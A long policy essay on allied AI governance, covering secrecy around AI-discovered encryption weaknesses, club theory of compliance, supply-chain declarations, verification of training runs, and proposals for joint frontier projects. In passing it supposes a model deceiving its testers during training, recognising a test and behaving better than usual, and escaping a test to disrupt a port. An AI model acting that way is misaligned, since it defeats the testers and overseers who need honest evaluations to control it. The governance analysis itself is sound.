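Sharing can also stop for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Cipher Brief's *Trump and Europe's Intelligence Sharing Problem* reports that in 1973 Henry Kissinger told the NSA to stop sharing intercepted communications with its British counterpart, to bring Britain into line on foreign policy. An ally that gets all its AI warnings from one government could lose them in a similar dispute.

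### The weaknesses in encryption

The hardest case so far became public in December 2026. Cryptographers normally publish the weaknesses they find, because people trust a code only after many have failed to break it. Anthropic had followed that custom in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use.

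Later findings did concern systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

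HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes an NSA request that the two companies pause this research and continue it only through small, defined teams that coordinate with the agency. The companies replied publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says this reply appears to confirm that the tests continue, though the companies did not say directly whether they had agreed to the request. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios described the agency's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime".

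Allies learned of the discovery in very different ways. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. As one would expect under originator control, he would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who found the weakness and why it was secret were "for NSA".

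EU governments had much less information. According to a Politico report carried by Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site, European officials had to weigh the risks and calm the public with few reliable facts. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to receive the most important facts late. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission nevertheless shared the American concern, and that German authorities did not rule out bringing forward their deadlines for new encryption. They were considering this expensive change even though the basis for the warning had not been published.

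### Too few and too many

Some Americans would say that Europe is to blame for its own exclusion. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* made that case when Europe had no access to Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, citing heavy regulation, a lack of AI expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. The point about distrust may be fair, but the one about expertise does not apply to encryption, since two Belgians designed the world's most widely used cipher and Europeans did much of the work on the post-quantum standards.

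Leaving out such people makes the finding harder to check. When an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it works. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that subtler results are harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof may prove slightly the wrong thing, so human experts have to read it. If only a handful of Americans may do so, an error could send every ally into a costly rush or leave them all too relaxed.

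Delay also does harm. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted files to read later. Under a rule from the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca, some secrets will come out too early if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years that files must stay secret, y is the years needed to move to new encryption, and z is the years until someone can break the old kind. Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for ten years, the move takes four, and an attacker needs eight. Then every cable sent during those four years is exposed. If a late warning makes the ministry start six months later, the attacker collects six more months of cables.

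An ally may also wonder about the motive for a delay. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks other people's codes, and unrepaired weaknesses help it do that. Nothing published suggests that the agency held this finding back to spy. But an ally with no information cannot rule that out, and such suspicion does lasting damage to a partnership.

It is just as easy to tell too many people. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 1% chance each year of leaking it or having it stolen. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%, and with 200 it is about 87%. Repairs can also reveal a secret. In January 2018, outsiders noticed programmers making odd changes to common software, worked out that most modern processors had a serious flaw, and forced the makers to announce it six days early.

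Secrecy will not last in any case. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory, perhaps in a country that will not call the NSA, may find them too. The time gained is valuable only if allies use it to replace their encryption, and they can do that without knowing the method. It therefore makes sense to divide the finding:

| What to share | With whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The method | A few national agencies and vetted outside experts, including some from affected allies | Within days, so that they can check it |
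| The systems affected and the urgency | Cyber agencies of all members, and the makers of the products | As soon as the checkers confirm it |
| The existence of a weakness and what to do | The public | On the same day in every member state |

A recent review suggests that using outside experts is realistic. A new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which includes scholars from Cornell, Michigan and MIT, examined a different Anthropic result, published on 30 November, on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports their view that a practical attack remained very far off. A similar group with security clearances could examine a secret finding.

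The NSA issued its public warning two days after Anthropic published that result, and should have made clear whether the two were connected. Whitehouse had to distinguish them the next day. Even then, the Italian news outlet TGCOM24 reported an emergency meeting of European intelligence chiefs and linked the alarm to Mythos, although the companies had been testing unreleased models. A confused company might have stopped moving to the new standards, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. One more sentence from the agency would have prevented the confusion without helping an attacker.

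Allies could also ask when the government that holds a secret finding will finish protecting its own most sensitive systems. If it had to answer, they could judge the urgency without learning the method. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and critical ones sooner. Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The difference may arise because AI companies run newer software than most ministries, but an official in The Hague can't tell.

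## Why members would comply

A member can promise to warn its allies within 48 hours and then keep quiet because the news would hurt a company at home. Promises about testing and access come under the same strain. Governments face three separate problems here:

- Joining: A state must conclude that it is better off inside the arrangement. The United States stayed out of the Paris declaration.
- Keeping its word: A member must follow the rules even when breaking them pays. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, but in 2026 a White House office asked companies to keep new models from the British testers.
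- Making companies obey: A government may be sincere and still have no law that lets it stop a release.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, ran into the first two problems. The United States helped design it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, missed its target and withdrew. European governments dealt with the third by passing a law that required power stations and factories to hold permits for their emissions.

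### Clubs and free riders

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) attributes the failure of climate treaties to free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing its share. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten countries of equal size would each set a tenth of the right price, and with countries' real sizes the average is about 12%.

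The same reasoning applies to AI. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it would suffer about a quarter of the harm from a dangerous AI system, in this model it has reason to take only about a quarter of the care that the world as a whole would want.

Nordhaus's remedy is a club. He gives four conditions for a successful one:

1. Members share a resource that many can use at once.
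2. Each member gains from belonging, even after paying its dues.
3. Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves.
4. Nobody wants to leave.

In Nordhaus's climate club, members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. He considers whether the United States would gain by joining if the other rich countries had already joined at a price of $25 a ton. It would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside if the tariff were 4%, partly because it would then gain from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

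He then ran the model for 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25, every region joined if the tariff was 2% or more. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to bring them all in, because cutting emissions had become so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A club that demands more of its members therefore has to offer larger rewards or threaten larger penalties.

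In his model, Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments ratify and carry out whatever they negotiate, so he addresses whether countries join but not whether members cheat. He also warns that penalty tariffs could damage the open trading system and should be used only if the benefits are worth that risk.

Every country emits carbon dioxide, but only a few have frontier AI developers, so an AI club needs fewer members than a climate club to be effective. However, Nordhaus did not model damage that becomes catastrophic past some threshold, and he notes that such damage would raise different problems. A single careless developer might cause an AI disaster, so a club that covered nine developers out of ten could still fail completely.

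Safety also makes a poor reward for membership, since outsiders benefit too when a developer repairs a dangerous model. The reward has to be something members can withhold from outsiders, such as access to models, early warnings or chips. Members should avoid negotiating it country by country. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally, until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any other split invites a similar deal. A standard package for every member would discourage this kind of bargaining, but the "trusted partners" scheme would encourage it if Washington settled terms with each partner separately.

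### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Let full access to frontier models be worth V = 10 to a state, and let the rules cost it c = 6 in testing, delays and lost sales. Let r be the chance that the promised access is actually delivered, and P the penalty for staying out. The state joins if

rV + P > c

Without a penalty, the state joins only if it believes r is above 0.6. If r is 0.8, access is worth 8 on average, so the state joins without a penalty. If r is 0.5, access is worth only 5, and the state joins only if the penalty is above 1.

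The American cut-off in June 2026 and the dispute over British testers gave allies reason to lower their estimate of r. At a Paris conference in early December, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). At the same event, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML promised to build European computing capacity. If they succeed, V will fall as well, because a state with a decent substitute needs American access less.

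Unreliable access for allies (a low r) also hurts the United States. It can use threats to make up for the unreliability, but threats give allies another reason to look for substitutes. A binding duty to consult allies before cutting off their access would raise r and do far less damage than a trade war.

The same numbers can be used for cheating. Suppose a member breaks the rules, saves the cost c, and has a chance q of being caught, in which case it loses its access and pays the penalty P. It does better to comply if

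q(rV + P) > c

| r | P | rV + P | Does the state join? | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | Yes | Above 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | No | Does not arise |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | Yes | Above 86% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12 | Yes | Above 50% |

A state that barely gains from joining will cheat unless it is almost certain to be caught. An arrangement can therefore attract many signatures and still have poor compliance, especially if its members cannot check on each other.

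The formula works worst for the United States, which already has the models. Allies would have to reward it with things it lacks, such as reliable supplies of chip machinery, skilled testers and warnings from their own networks. These are valuable, but Washington already gets most of them without accepting limits on what it does.

### Chips, certificates and customers

Proposals for an AI club differ mainly in what members would withhold from outsiders. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes withholding chips. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and stopping non-members from undercutting these two efforts. Their joint control of the chip supply chain would let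 them offer chips as a reward and withhold them as a penalty.

Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment is a strong penalty because the United States and its partners hold parts of the supply chain that nobody can replace quickly. It takes effect slowly, though, because chips already delivered keep working for years. Suppliers also lose sales when they refuse a customer, which makes Nordhaus's third condition harder to meet, and the excluded state has more reason to make its own chips and equipment. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but in 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC still produced a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei using older equipment.

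Atoms for Peace is also an awkward precedent for sharing. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. AI chips are even easier to divert, because the same chip can train a medical model or a dangerous one. O'Keefe's plan would need a way to check how members use their chips after delivery.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade in finished goods to encourage compliance. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, if their regulations met international standards. Members could then ban imports of any goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction.

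Aviation already works similarly. The US aviation regulator rates other countries' regulators, and if one fails, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and took more than two years to recover it. This gave Mexican airlines a strong motive to press their government for better oversight. AI companies in an uncertified country would have the same motive, and the international body would not need to inspect each of them.

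Banning imports by the AI used to make them would be harder than banning aeroplanes by their flag, because a customs officer cannot see which model wrote the software in a washing machine. Nordhaus found that a comparable idea, duties on the carbon used to make each import, was complicated and did little to draw countries in. He preferred a uniform tariff because it requires no tracing. A ban would hurt more than a duty, but it would still require tracing, which would be harder for AI because so many exporters use some. Members could start with AI services and extend the ban to goods such as washing machines later. A penalty on all of a country's goods would avoid the tracing, though Nordhaus thought his own version would require changes to trade law.

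It is also unclear whether anyone would refuse the United States a certificate, because few governments would ban American goods to uphold a testing standard.

In an October 2026 commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers use the leverage they already have by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety. To enter the markets of India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU states, companies would have to accept mandatory testing before release and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these states to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and point out that more than 30 political leaders have now endorsed the September call.

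This plan's great advantage is that it does not need American consent. The companies want these customers, not least ChatGPT's many users in India. Its main weakness is that companies can withhold models the customers want. Meta did this in 2024, when it kept a new model from the European Union because it considered the rules unpredictable, and Europeans went without it. If a company did that to all the members at once, the first government to relax its rules would get the model before its neighbours. The American government might also retaliate, as President Trump has threatened to do with tariffs over foreign rules on technology companies.

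A market condition also cannot constrain a model that a company uses only internally, or open weights that anyone can download. It works best for large commercial models. A group could make the condition more credible by starting with a modest requirement, such as an outside test with a fixed deadline. This keeps c low in Nordhaus's terms, so a company loses more by leaving the market than by taking the test.

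### The San Francisco Declaration

Governments have so far put most of their effort into using chips as leverage. Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, has grown quickly since December 2025. Its members include Norway and Finland, which launched the September call for mandatory testing. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026. The declaration favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

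On 15 November, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which they agree on what they want to protect:

- Sensitive technologies: goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, where theft or misuse could give a hostile actor an advantage or endanger the signatories' security.
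- Critical infrastructure: the ports, transport, energy and communications networks on which those supply chains depend, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five: one to promote policies that favour innovation, one to promote the use of AI in important industries, and three to deal with cooperation on supplies, secure supply-chain hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. At the signing, governments discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

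More signatures may follow. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days. Anews adds the European Commission to the list. There appears to be no public confirmation that any of them signed. The Dutch signature would matter most because of ASML.

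The declaration's wording is softer than the commitment to protect AI technology that Korea JoongAng Daily reported. The governments "declare our common understanding" and "affirm" that protection is "a shared endeavor". They call cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies" important, which leaves each government with the policies it already had. The declaration sets no deadline, penalty or complaints procedure, and it does not call for ratification. By the usual tests, it is a political statement with no legal force. A signatory that let restricted chips through its ports would be embarrassed but would not break any promise that a court could enforce.

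Funding could make the declaration more effective. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Congress controls the money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

On the day the US and nine allies signed the declaration on AI supply chains, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The rule is American law, and a data-centre owner in Singapore who ignores it risks losing their supply of chips. The rule will probably change more behaviour than the declaration, although the other nine governments had no vote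 on the rule.

### Secure supplies and safe models

Supply-chain security means that members can get the chips, minerals and power they need, and that rivals cannot steal or cut them off. Governing model risk means finding out what a finished model can do and controlling how people build, release and use it. The two overlap in places:

| Event | San Francisco Declaration | Rules on model risk |
|---|---|---|
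| A supplier cuts off rare earths | Covered | Not covered |
| A smuggler diverts advanced chips | Covered | Covered only indirectly |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Probably covered, as theft of software | Covered |
| An agent escapes a test and disrupts a port | Covers the port, says nothing of the test | Covered |
| A paying customer uses a model to design a virus | Doubtful: it mentions misuse but sets no duty | Covered |

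A company could build a dangerous model using only allied chips in an allied data centre, with every shipment following the rules. Pax Silica has no common test that would reveal the danger, no capability threshold and no duty to report an incident. Its June declaration leans against strict regulation. Governments should therefore not count Pax Silica membership as a contribution to testing.

Secure supply chains can support rules on models, because members cannot credibly threaten to withhold chips that smugglers will sell anyway. Model weights also need protection, whatever else governments decide. The working group on security and resilience could take up model testing too, if members with testing institutes asked for it. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Britain are well placed to ask, since they belong to both Pax Silica and the testing network NAAIMES.

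### What members can check today

The second inequality in the worked example depends on q, the chance of catching a cheat. For AI, q varies greatly with what a member has promised.

Chips are the easiest to check, at least in large numbers. A big data centre shows up in satellite images, draws a lot of power and needs thousands of parts with serial numbers. Small consignments are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had built software that reports roughly where a chip is, but customers choose whether to install it.

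The State Department has proposed the Silicon Highway, a shipping scheme that would use cryptographic records to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times found that the department offered up to $50 million for it, though the public listing gave total funding as $0. Such a scheme could show that a crate reached its declared destination, but not what the buyer did with the chips inside.

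Training runs are much harder for inspectors to check. They can estimate how much computing power a building contains, but they cannot tell from electricity bills whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Yonadav Shavit's "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023) outlines a possible solution in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and the developer would later hand over a record of its training. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the record and the snapshots matched.

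Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Inspectors would therefore detect the run about 95% of the time, well above the 75% in the example. But the calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that the chips' logs are accurate, and neither is yet true. It also assumes a large run, and many of the strongest models now take less computing power to train than legislators expected.

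*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, offers a more hopeful view of the long run. It identifies six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Using several would make it harder for a violator to evade them all. Most of the technical approaches still need development, so a treaty signed now would have to rely heavily on people. Governments' best way to detect a secret training run may be through an engineer who knows about it and trusts a confidential channel enough to report it.

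Test results are partly verifiable. An institute with access can repeat a test and compare the logs. It can also take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, to check that the company later released the same model it submitted. A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a company can change how a model behaves with new instructions or tools without altering the weights. The fingerprint also doesn't help if a model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

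Allies could build their first rules around what they can already verify. A promise to submit every new model for testing is fairly easy to check because releases are public, whereas outsiders would find it almost impossible to check a promise to limit AI-led research inside a company.

### Laws that reach companies

A declaration does not bind a country's developers, so even an honest government needs another way to bind them. The EU has one in its AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can examine a model, order its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

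American companies took a different route in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the three companies plan to set up this body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would write standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They have not yet explained how the body would enforce its standards.

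The proposed authority is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, but it lacks FINRA's legal backing. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, a government agency supervises it, and a broker it expels can no longer trade legally. A developer could leave the new authority and keep selling its models.

The companies' body could still be useful, because its engineers would know the technology better than most officials do and could revise a standard in weeks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does not count voluntary company promises as rules, because companies have no mandate to govern, unless a law recognises those promises as evidence of compliance. The EU did something close to this with its code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements.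 California went further in SB 53. Large developers there write their own safety frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. Allied governments could treat the new authority's standards in the same way after reviewing them.

Breaking the law also has to cost a company more than it saves. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act. If a safety test would delay a release and cost the developer $500 million, the maximum fine deters it from skipping the test only if the chance of being fined is above one in three. A regulator with few staff may not impose fines that reliably. The power to order a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose its European sales as well.

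National law has a further gap that an allied arrangement is likely to inherit. The AI Act does not apply to systems built exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and many other countries make similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that any rules for such systems are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. An official in Canberra can look up what a French hospital's AI supplier must do, but would have to ask the French government what rules apply when its army uses a version of the same model.

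## Joint development and voting rules

Testing networks, access deals and export rules all leave companies to build frontier models. Some researchers want allied governments to build these models together instead. No company could then refuse these governments access, but they would have to agree on who pays, who may use a model and when to stop training it.

### Building, studying and regulating

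A joint frontier project is an institution that buys chips, employs researchers, and trains frontier models that it owns. A joint safety laboratory studies how to control AI but does not try to build the strongest model, and a regulator sets rules for developers without building anything. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates the two research bodies. Its "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or spread advanced models, while its "AI Safety Project" would do large-scale technical safety research, drawing on experts from companies and civil society.

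If a model started to deceive its testers halfway through training, a safety laboratory would try to find out why, and a regulator could order the developer to stop. A joint project would be the developer, so it would have to decide whether to abandon a run on which it had already spent its members' money. It would therefore need an outside regulator as much as any company does.

### Belfield's four institutions

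Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, offers the fullest plan for an allied project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), finished in September 2024 and published in 2025, he proposes four institutions held together by access to advanced chips.

| Institution | Precedent | Main job | Use of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Approval of nuclear plants | Check large training runs at home | Companies that refuse oversight cannot build up large stocks |
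| International AI Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency | Set common safeguards, monitor them and spread benefits | Its findings show which states qualify for chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Control exports of the most advanced chips | States that fail the agency's standards cannot import them in quantity |
| Allied public-private partnership | F-35 fighter programme | Train frontier models jointly | It gets the newest chips first |

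Domestic regulation would first require companies to notify their government before starting a large training run. Later, companies would need approval for these runs, the biggest data centres would send usage reports to auditors, and regulators would decide whether a finished model could be sold. The international agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes. Its members would agree on test methods, then monitor whether companies kept their promises, and eventually inspect data centres.

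The chip agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity number. Members would then add random audits, build security features into the chips, and finally refuse to export chips to states outside the agency's system. Belfield expects this refusal to hurt those states because each new generation of chips outperforms the last, so they could not rely on a stockpile for long.

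Each institution depends on the others. The agency checks compliance with national rules, and exporters rely on its findings to know whom they may supply. Governments have a reason to accept inspection because they could get chips in return. Belfield thinks building all this could take decades, but that each early step is useful by itself.

Belfield assumes throughout that progress will keep requiring much more computing power. He expects a training run of 10^29 operations to be possible by 2030, and acknowledges that his scenarios would be far less compelling if algorithms improved enough to change the trend. By 2026, most new Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Companies still want very large numbers of chips for research and for serving customers, but a state without the newest chips can do more than he assumed.

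### What the allied partnership would do

The partnership would bring together the United States, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. Belfield divides its growth into five phases:

1. Members agree on a pilot and promise to buy chips from the next generation before factories make them.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with tests before, during and after the run.
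3. If the pilot works, they pay for a larger cluster and a new model every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest products to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, so private and national projects have reason to join it.
5. The partnership reaches agreements with rivals, who stay outside but receive evidence about its training runs.

Members could use the finished model over the internet from central servers, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Local copies would keep working if access to the central servers were cut off, but inspectors would have to make sure that no licence-holder copied the weights or retrained the model for something dangerous.

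In Belfield's judgement, the partnership is better than a private project or a purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resisting misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. Feasibility matters most, because the partnership has to start before it can provide any of the other benefits.

Washington would make the decisions. Belfield considers voting possible but unlikely, since votes could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies would have "voice" and "exit", meaning they could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections and leave. The F-35 programme works similarly, with three tiers of partners whose contributions affect how much technology they receive and how early. But the partnership's clusters would probably be in the United States under American guard, so an ally's threat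 to leave would lose much of its force once it had invested in them.

### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further, proposing a single institution with the exclusive right to train models above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would make cloud companies block larger training runs everywhere else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most human work at least as well as people.

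They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the limit would have banned repeating a training run that OpenAI had already completed. Narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build stronger ones; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate teams on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

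Hausenloy and colleagues admit several weaknesses in their proposal. Better algorithms would force members to keep lowering the limit, safer designs might perform worse, and one centre might progress more slowly than many competing teams. Wide membership would also make secrets harder to keep. They set aside whether governments would accept the ban, and propose no voting rule for deciding when a model is safe enough to continue.

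MAGIC would concentrate development through a worldwide ban, and would eventually admit every country, including China. Belfield's partnership would concentrate it by buying the best chips first, and would keep rivals out.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 because accelerators had become too expensive for most European countries to build alone. Frontier AI is expensive too, so politicians often call for a "CERN for AI" without agreeing on what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, contrasts a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the strongest models, with a "CERN for AI for Good", which would work on public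 goods such as clean energy and medical research.

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen promised to repeat CERN's success, but the project she announced was the EU's planned gigafactories. A Commission spokeswoman called the reference to CERN symbolic and said the initiative was normally for EU countries, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. In a different kind of project, CERN itself agreed with Mistral in October 2026 to build Flare, a model trained on simulated particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

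Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails because frontier AI requires more secrecy. Particle physics has few military uses, so rival states can work on it together, whereas a frontier model may help its owner break into a rival's networks.

One European design, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, does set out who would control the project. EU states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would have the final say, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the project's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The project would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU law already provides for research programmes.

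Governments have agreed to much less than running an AI developer together. In February 2026 the EU opened a competition in which one winner would use shared European supercomputers to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026)). The next day Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent to cooperate on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026)).

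### Intelsat and a newer design

Intelsat offers better evidence on how allies might share control of a valuable technology. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes their agreement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

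Members invested capital and received satellite service, technical information and a financial return. Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected use. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay such a decision but could not block it permanently if the other three supported the United States.

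Intelsat's founders negotiated the interim agreements in two years, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. Intelsat had worldwide coverage by 1969. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and ended an American company's role as manager.

Allies accepted American control of the joint satellite project in the 1960s because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated. Waiting to renegotiate would be riskier with AI, because decisions made in the first few years may determine who has power afterwards. Forethought also points out that AI has greater military importance and that governments were much more involved in early satellite work than they are in AI. However, the United States depends on allied chipmakers today, whereas it could have built the satellites alone.

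Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative design adapted from Intelsat. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other founders would own 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

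The first of those requirements may be weaker than it looks, because only countries would vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody cast votes for those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The main check on it would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. These measures would protect allies better than a right to complain, because they would still work if an American president ignored the treaty.

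### Building without the United States

Other designs leave the United States out. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computers but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff. Most of the work would happen at a few central sites, run by appointed leaders under the members' oversight.

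They would have to close a wide gap in computing power. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They are more hopeful about talent, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to leave.

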